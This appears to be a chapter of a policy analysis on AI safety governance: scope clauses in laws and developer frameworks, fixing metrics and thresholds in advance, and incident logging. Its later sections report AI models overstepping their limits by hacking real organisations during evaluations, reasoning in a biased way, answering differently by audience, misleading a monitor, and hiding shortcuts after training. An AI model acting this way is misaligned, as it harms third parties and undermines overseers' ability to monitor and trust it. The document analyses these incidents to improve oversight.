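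### Disputes about what the law covers

Laws can have the same problems as company frameworks. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the July attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, and later signed the narrower SB 53. Wiener now says that narrowing the law was a mistake. If he is right, the remedy is to amend it. The narrower bill was chosen deliberately, which is a reason not to read a wider scope into the text after an incident.

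SB 53's category for deceptive models also shows how joining conditions with "and" can narrow a scope. An incident must meet all three of the category's conditions, so doubt about any one is enough to leave it outside. Arnold and Llerena applied the conditions to the July attack and found none that it clearly met.

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI could argue that this covers an internal evaluation, especially of an unreleased model. But one of the two models in the July incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Nolan describes as newly released, so the exclusion may not have covered it.

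Other parts of the Act also make the exclusion less certain. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a model that escapes from a sealed test does not clearly count as being tested in those conditions. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A narrower interpretation is that the duty begins when a provider releases a model, and then includes risks from developing that model further.

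New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool roughly meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

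Usually only the employer knows how much weight it gave the output. An outsider who finds no published audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that its tool fell outside it. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the gap may be due to a more careful search rather than a broader interpretation of the law, and the potential cases are not proven violations. Even so, a low official count is weak evidence of compliance when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered.

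### How to draft the scope

A drafter should first put every trigger in one list and state whether all of them must be true or any one is enough. The drafter can include explanations of risk with the list, but should state that they add no conditions. It then helps to list the result for each possible combination, as in the table for the February clause. The table should include cases where a condition is unknown, because there will often be questions about a new model that no existing test can answer.

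The scope should explicitly cover internal use and testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally, but its separate clause on misalignment safeguards refers to deployment, so it is unclear whether that clause covers evaluations. Cybersecurity evaluators often need a model that does not refuse dangerous requests, so requiring every safeguard during testing would be impractical. The drafter can instead list the protections that must stay on, such as monitoring and limits on network access.

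A scope also needs to define its period and model versions carefully. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the new mode had been running on a new model. If the scope had applied to each named version and mode, it would have mattered less which model the mode ran on.

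One example in the Preparedness Framework, which covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", has a similar weakness. Taken literally, it excludes an update whose large improvement OpenAI expected, although the framework's general test might still cover it. The developer's expectations should not matter if the purpose is to find dangerous models.

Decided examples show how the drafter would apply the words to awkward cases. They should include cases on both sides of the boundary, with a date and a short reason for each. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. One sentence about specialised models in the original framework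 would have settled whether the limit applied, and readers could have judged any exemption before xAI relied on it.

The document should also name who decides unclear cases, set a deadline for the decision and state which reading applies until then. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes the final decision. But the framework sets no deadline or interim rule, and it lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the group.

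A better-drafted scope does not strengthen a duty that requires very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of what the framework's text commits the company to do. The framework describes the safeguards in its appendix as illustrative and allows OpenAI's leaders to accept whatever risk remains. With a precise scope, a reviewer could determine when OpenAI owed safeguards against misalignment, but not how good those safeguards had to be.

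### Which reading should apply during doubt?

Under a strict default, a developer must treat a doubtful case as covered until someone decides otherwise. The main argument for this is that the developer wrote the words and can clarify them at any time. Contract law often applies a similar principle, interpreting unclear terms against the party that drafted them. A strict default also gives the developer a reason to find ambiguities early instead of rewarding it for leaving them alone, as a lenient default does. AI Lab Watch had identified the February problem by September 2025, when OpenAI could have fixed it with one sentence.

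The strict default is worthwhile when the probability that safeguards are needed exceeds C/H, where C is the cost of applying them while the question is open and H is the expected harm from omitting them when they are needed. If C is $10 million and H is $1 billion, the threshold is 1%. For a minor rule with the same cost and an expected harm of $20 million, it is 50%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest using a strict default for catastrophic risks and not for every reporting duty.

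The drawbacks can be substantial. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Delays can also keep useful security tools from people who defend computer systems. SB 53 lets developers choose most of their commitments, so a company that expects a strict reading of every doubtful phrase may promise less or keep its detailed promises in a voluntary document. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that the law prescribes little, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards.

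Another objection is fair notice, since a developer shouldn't face a penalty for failing to guess which of two reasonable meanings an official would prefer. This is a strong objection to imposing a strict reading afterwards. Doing that to OpenAI's February clause would add a default that the framework never contained, which is also retroactive reinterpretation. The objection is much weaker when the document states the default in advance, because the developer then knows what to do while the meaning is uncertain.

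If the decision-maker must rule within 14 days, a developer with a good case for an exemption loses at most two weeks. For rules about catastrophic risk, a strict default with a short deadline seems better than letting a company that is about to release a product interpret the rule in the meantime.

### The February clause redrafted

A stricter version of OpenAI's clause could read as follows. The numerical limits are examples.

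1. **Trigger.** OpenAI will apply the safeguards in Appendix C.2 when both (a) and (b) are true: (a) it has rated a model High or Critical in cybersecurity, or cannot rule out such a rating; (b) the model is in internal use.
2. **Autonomy.** Long-range autonomy is not a condition. OpenAI may offer its absence as evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, but only if a test that it named in advance supports this.
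3. **Internal use.** This includes use by staff or automated agents, evaluations, and training in which the model can use tools. It excludes trials with no more than 20 users and no access to tools or networks.
4. **Versions and period.** The clause covers every version and mode of the model from first internal use until withdrawal. A new version keeps the previous version's rating until it receives its own.
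5. **Examples.** The clause covers a model that OpenAI treats as High only as a precaution. It covers a cybersecurity evaluation in which the model does not refuse dangerous requests. It does not cover a ten-person trial of a model without tools.
6. **Doubt.** The Safety Advisory Group will decide doubtful cases in writing within 14 days. Until it decides, the clause applies.

This version adopts the critics' reading and goes further by replacing "large-scale" with a narrow exclusion. OpenAI could have stated its own intended rule just as clearly by adding "(c) the model has long-range autonomy" to the trigger, requiring all three conditions, and deleting the second item. It would also have had to state whether (c) counts as true or false when no reliable test for it exists.

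Under the stricter version, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out a High rating and was using the model internally. By its own account, its monitoring was inadequate, so it would have had to strengthen its controls, restrict internal use or amend the clause before going ahead. Under the narrower version, whether OpenAI complied would depend on how the clause treated unknown autonomy. If the clause treated it as absent, OpenAI would have complied, but outsiders would have known since April 2025 that the safeguards depended on a capability the company could not reliably measure.

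The July evaluation would fall under the stricter version even though OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for testing. Appendix C.2 allows a developer to rely on close oversight or restricted access instead of the model's good behaviour, so the evaluators could have let the model attempt dangerous tasks while keeping those protections.

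## Fixing metrics and thresholds before the results are in

A developer that knows which cases a rule covers still has to decide how to count them and how high a count is too high. In 2026 Anthropic twice had to judge whether AI was close to taking over its research or greatly speeding it up. Outside reviewers mostly accepted its conclusions about risk but disputed how it counted the answers to a staff survey and how it described a number just under a threshold.

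### A survey of 16 employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A model that could do researchers' work might speed up AI or weapons development so much that people could not manage the dangers. The model scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer showed its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

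The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to employees whose answers implied more risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question.

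| Way of counting | Employees who put the chance below 50% |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 of 16 |
| After follow-up, with the missing answer shown separately | 15 of 16, and 1 without a direct answer |
| After follow-up, leaving out the missing answer | 15 of 15 |
| After follow-up, counting the missing answer as below 50% | 16 of 16 |

Anthropic had disclosed the five first answers in the model's system card. It explained that these employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic had 15 answers to its question and should have reported that number. In its original review, METR treated the miscount as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

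Following up with only some respondents can bias a count even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 employees take a survey and 20 of them think the chance is at least 50%. One in ten of those 20, and one in ten of the other 80, misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The company receives 26 high answers, 18 of them intended and 8 mistaken. If it questions only those 26 people and the 8 correct themselves, the count falls to 18. That is 2 too low, because the company never questioned the two people who gave a low answer by mistake.

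One-sided follow-up can help, since a count of 18 is closer to the truth than 26. But it can only lower the count, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than in a survey. If a third of the 18 back down, the count falls to 12, which is further from the truth than the first answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by sending all 16 people the same clarification and publishing both rounds of answers.

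The answer options were a more serious weakness, because 16 people who all put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff and none had thought the threshold was met, up to 17% of staff could still have thought it was, at 95% confidence.

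METR had smaller objections to the wording. The survey's introduction described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards low answers. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

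METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey did little to support it.

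### How the research threshold changed

The survey addressed one part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Another part sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research without replacing the researchers. Anthropic has changed the wording of both. The table compares Version 2.2 (May 2025) with Version 3.4 (2026), as described in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

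| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher | A model can stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| What must speed up | Growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model | Progress in AI capabilities |
| How much | Two years of average 2018–2024 growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase | Two years of baseline progress in one year |
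| Baseline | The 2018–2024 average | Both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace observed without it |
| Cause | A model's ability to cause the acceleration | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
| Evidence | Observed or projected | Observed or expected |

*Effective training compute* combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

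The first row changed the most. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher but no senior one would have crossed the older threshold but not the newer one. The other changes have plausible reasons. A company that doubles its progress by buying more chips hasn't shown that AI is improving AI, so it makes sense to ask about the cause. But a verdict under one version is weak evidence of the verdict under another. Anthropic lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the last took effect a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report.

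The choice of what to measure also matters, because research staff can become much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. In Version 3.4, Anthropic also warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

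Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the two numbers could both be right. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or between four and nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. A threshold of "twice as fast" would therefore be much lower if it referred to labour rather than overall progress.

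### A factor of 1.97

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version that METR read. There it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

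Both statements can be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "less than 2" could also describe 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it, which gives Anthropic's answer some support.

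METR produced a separate estimate for October 2026, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

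According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who waited for the results could therefore choose a figure above or below two and defend it. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the other evidence was also open to several interpretations.

Even when everyone agrees on the estimate, the verdict depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. The next table applies five possible rules to METR's main result.

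| Rule for deciding whether the factor has reached 2 | Verdict with an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
|---|---|
| The best estimate must be at least 2 | Not reached |
| Round the best estimate to a whole number first | Reached |
| The whole interval must be above 2 | Not reached |
| Assume 2 unless the whole interval is below it | Reached |
| The chance of 2 or more must be at least 25% | Reached, with a chance of roughly 40% |

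The 40% is a rough figure that assumes 1.9 is equally likely to be too high or too low. It covers only the speed-up, but under the policy, the share of it that comes from AI also matters. METR subjectively estimated about 80% for October, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

As with doubtful scopes, the right rule depends on how damaging a false alarm would be. A 25% chance may be enough to justify closer monitoring and better security, but a developer might reasonably want stronger evidence before halting development. If an early-warning threshold requires the whole interval to be above two, the warning would usually come late.

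### What "observe or expect" allows

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with US regulators for a planned public share sale. It warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold, and in another on 10 November it said that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

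The day before, Anthropic had written in a system card that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

In November, Anthropic strictly applied wording that was already in force, so its decision was not a retroactive reinterpretation of the rule. Under Version 3.4, the company meets the acceleration threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling, and Version 2.2 had already allowed it to use projections. The decision also doesn't show that the August statement was wrong, because that statement described the speed-up so far, and a company can be below a factor of two while expecting to pass it.

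Expectations are worth including because benchmark scores come at the end of a research process. By the time a doubling appears in the scores, the faster research has already happened. A developer that waits for the scores may put its safeguards in place after the period when it needed them most.

But the word "expect" needs a date and a probability. Read literally, it would cover a company that expects its progress to double in 2035. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue that "expect" means "be almost certain". In its filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The evidence it redacted from METR's report also included its forecasts for future models. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the November forecast was wrong.

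Cotra's view shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic's announcement, she concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed the threshold. She based this on observed progress, so she reached the same conclusion as Anthropic for different reasons.

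A more precise version might read, "Anthropic meets this threshold when it puts the chance of a doubling within the next six months at 30% or more." The company could publish its percentage forecast every quarter and later publish what happened. This would not reveal how its models work. With four forecasts a year, it would take a long time to tell whether the company was well calibrated, but readers would at least know what it had predicted.

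The policy is also vague about what happens once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. But when it announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". A developer that leaves its response open can accept that it has met a threshold and still argue about whether anything has to change.

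### Limits that grow after each narrow escape

A threshold can also move a little at a time, with a technical justification at every step. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had dealt with earlier damage to these rings.

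The rings' design did not allow for any damage. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could withstand more than they had seen and accepted erosion within that margin. On later flights, the erosion was deeper and gas passed the first ring. The engineers came to accept this too, partly because the second ring was a backup. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their reasons.

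The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, criticised one of these reasons. Officials had argued that if gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius, there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last were also weak evidence of safety. If every flight carries the same risk, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 12% per flight, at 95% confidence.

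The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because the forecast temperature was much lower than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Some participants later said that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it raised a limit each time a model exceeded it without visible harm. New knowledge about the cause of a breach can sometimes justify a higher limit, but the lack of visible harm is not enough. If the first limit is "no erosion" or "no attempts to disable monitoring", the developer should decide in advance what it will investigate after a breach and which findings would justify continuing.

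### What to settle before the data arrive

A metric specification needs to cover seven decisions. The example below applies them to the earlier promise to keep unauthorised actions to no more than 2% of agent runs.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Runs with at least one unauthorised action, including attempts that a safeguard blocked |
| Denominator | All runs that start between 1 January and 31 March |
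| Exclusions | None; the developer also publishes a separate figure for test runs |
| Missing data | A run without a usable log counts as a run with an unauthorised action |
| Rounding | The developer compares the unrounded rate with 2% |
| Uncertainty | The promise covers the runs in this period, so the developer compares the exact rate without a margin of error |
| Action | Above 2%, agents need human approval to change files until the developer has found and fixed the cause |

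Suppose the developer records 1,000 runs, of which 17 have an unauthorised action and 6 have no usable log. Counting the runs without usable logs as clean gives a rate of 1.7%, and leaving them out gives almost the same figure. Counting them as violations gives 2.3%, which breaks the promise. Under either of the first two rules, a developer would benefit from losing the logs of its worst runs, but the third seems harsh when a harmless outage caused the gap. One compromise is to allow a small number of missing logs, set beforehand, if the developer publishes the result with and without counting those runs as violations.

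The uncertainty rule can matter just as much. If the promise is about how the agents behave in general, the 1,000 runs are only a sample. With 17 violations and complete logs, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.7%, so the developer can't be confident that the rate is below 2%. If the whole interval had to be below 2%, the developer could have at most 11 violations in 1,000 runs, compared with 20 under the exact count.

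The developer should first write down what the metric is for, which helps settle awkward cases. Two people can then separately apply the metric's specification to invented records, including a blocked attempt, a duplicated run and a missing log. If they reach different verdicts, the developer needs to improve the wording. The developer should also record the date of the final version and any results its staff had seen by then. Once the real data arrive, it should report the result of the fixed calculation first and label any other analysis as a later addition.

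Doing this for the staff survey would have taken little work. Anthropic could have asked everyone for a percentage, sent all 16 people the same clarification, published both sets of answers and listed anyone without a direct answer as missing. It could also have named an extra test to run if anyone put the chance above, say, 10%. For the research threshold, it could name the index, the models to include, the baseline period and the statistical method. If several methods are equally good, it can agree to run all of them and decide in advance whether the middle result or the highest counts.

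### Evidence from medical trials

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied what happened when medical researchers began to name their main measure of success in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), they examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

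The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome there before publication. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they could have presented that measure as the main one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, depending on how many of the 12 were also among the 2 that succeeded on their registered outcome. This is close to the earlier rate, although it doesn't prove that the earlier researchers had switched outcomes.

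Kaplan and Irvin could not show that registration caused the fall. The registered trials were all later ones, so their comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around the same time. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Journals had also introduced stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin did check two other explanations, and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry funding did not account for the difference.

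The sample is also small, with 19 successful trials in total. The study is consistent with a large effect from fixing the outcome in advance, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to registration. The trials measured familiar outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths, which are easier to define beforehand than the abilities of a new AI model.

### Capabilities that nobody has seen yet

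Some people object that developers can't write a metric for a capability that does not exist yet. Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent. It had prepared tests of autonomous work in advance, but by February 2026 its model had become too capable for most of them to be useful. A company that had promised to use only those tests would have learned little.

But most of the survey's problems were unrelated to new capabilities. Anthropic could decide how to treat a missing answer or whom to contact again without knowing what Opus 4.6 could do, and it could have defined "expect" in July without knowing how quickly its research would accelerate in the autumn. A developer can settle these matters even when it is unsure what its next model will be able to do.

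A developer can also plan for its tests to stop being informative. One useful rule is that a test no longer counts as evidence of safety once a model scores above a set level, such as 80%. The developer must then use a named alternative or treat the capability as present. Similarly, medical researchers running an adaptive trial decide before it starts which early results would lead them to stop it or change the dose, so they can respond to surprises without making up rules afterwards.

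Some surprises will not fit any rule, such as a dangerous ability that no one had thought to test for. Even if the model has passed every planned test, the developer should then act on its judgement. It can add safeguards at once and write a metric for the next model. Using an unplanned analysis to relax a safeguard is harder to justify, especially when a release is pending.

Another drawback of fixing a metric is that a developer can train its models to do well on a published test without making them safer. Keeping the test questions secret helps, and the developer can still publish the rules for counting the answers. A specification should also have an expiry date. For models that change every few months, six months may be long enough, as long as the developer finishes the replacement before it sees the next set of results.

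## Recording events so that the entries can be understood later

A precise metric still depends on the entries it counts. In the earlier example, an AI agent tried at 14:02 to open a file it had no permission to open. The log might record this in one line:

`14:02 | agent-7 | open payroll.xlsx | blocked | action: none`

Even if nobody alters this line, a reviewer six months later may be unable to tell what happened. "Action: none" could mean that the agent did nothing, that a safeguard stopped it, or that an engineer saw the alert and let it pass. If the agent's task involved payroll, the mistake may have been in the permission settings. The company may also have changed the model behind "agent-7" several times since.

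### How an intact log loses its meaning

The meaning of a field can change while its name stays the same, for example when staff gradually start to label blocked attempts "no action". A reader who knows the date of the change can correct for it, as long as the log still records which attempts the safeguards blocked.

Labels cause a similar problem when someone adds them after an incident. The label "test artefact" has a different meaning depending on whether an engineer wrote it before anyone knew of any harm or a manager added it a week later. If the log has a single, undated label field, readers can't tell which happened.

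Gaps are the easiest part of a log to misread. An hour without entries may mean that no agent was running or that the logging service had failed, and a report of no incidents may mean only that nobody checked for them.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them afterwards. It began a much larger search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

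*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first results of Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, covering six runs, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

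Six runs in 141,006 are easy to miss by sampling. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

The larger search was incomplete too. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic described the wider search that followed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models in total.

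In his review of Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz reasonably asked why the company should be trusted to notice misbehaviour when it had missed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a search. But he also wrote that the models had open internet access in all 141,006 runs. Anthropic's figure counts every run in which access was possible, so his version makes the misconfiguration look more widespread than the figure supports.

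A report that a search found nothing also needs careful wording. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) wrote in *Update on Security at METR* that it "currently [had] no evidence" of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. A developer can make such a statement more useful by listing which runs it searched, how it searched them and which it left out. If Anthropic had checked its July search against a full list of its evaluation runs, it might have found the missing set sooner.

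### Two explanations for the same transcripts

Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine, but no prompt stated which systems it was allowed to attack. Reviewers therefore had a detailed account of each model's actions but no written scope to compare them with.

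In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the simulation. On 31 August, the company described a security failure and two alignment problems. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, although the transcripts of the first three incidents had not changed.

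The misconfiguration let the models reach the internet. Anthropic identified two separate reasons why some of them continued after seeing signs that the systems were real: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The strongest evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of them.

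Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real internet at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of the replays with these signs, much the same as without them. It abandoned its original route for publishing the package in every replay only when a message stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

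Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear scope in the prompt might therefore have prevented some of the harm, which partly supports the July explanation.

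The third model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. The transcript was accurate, but when Anthropic later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic changed its mind by reinterpreting an unchanged record, and the new interpretation was well supported. The company ran new experiments, explained why its view had changed and reached a conclusion less favourable to itself. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Some doubt remains, because replays cannot fully reproduce the original conditions and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about the evidence. But the company could not have run these tests without the full transcripts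 and the exact models.

### Why written reasoning is an unreliable log

Many AI models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. This reasoning can be a valuable record of why a model did something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the model produces this reasoning itself, and training or circumstances can change how well it reflects what the model is doing.

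Mythos 5's answers, for instance, depended on their apparent audience. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the incident to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question came as a private note.

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the accompanying claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident because the model had written about the harm it had caused, and without the reasoning it flagged nothing. A reviewer should therefore assess the actions once without the reasoning and once with it, and investigate any disagreement.

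Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

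This could mislead a reviewer. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number it left out would rise from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think shortcuts had fallen by 10% when they had risen by 26%. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

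Accidents of this kind don't always have such a clear effect. OpenAI found that systems used to score some of its recent models during training had been able to read the models' reasoning. It examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and its analysis included evidence that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake with some of its models. A developer should record whether this happened in training, since later readers need to know how far to trust the reasoning.

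### Who holds the records and who can explain them

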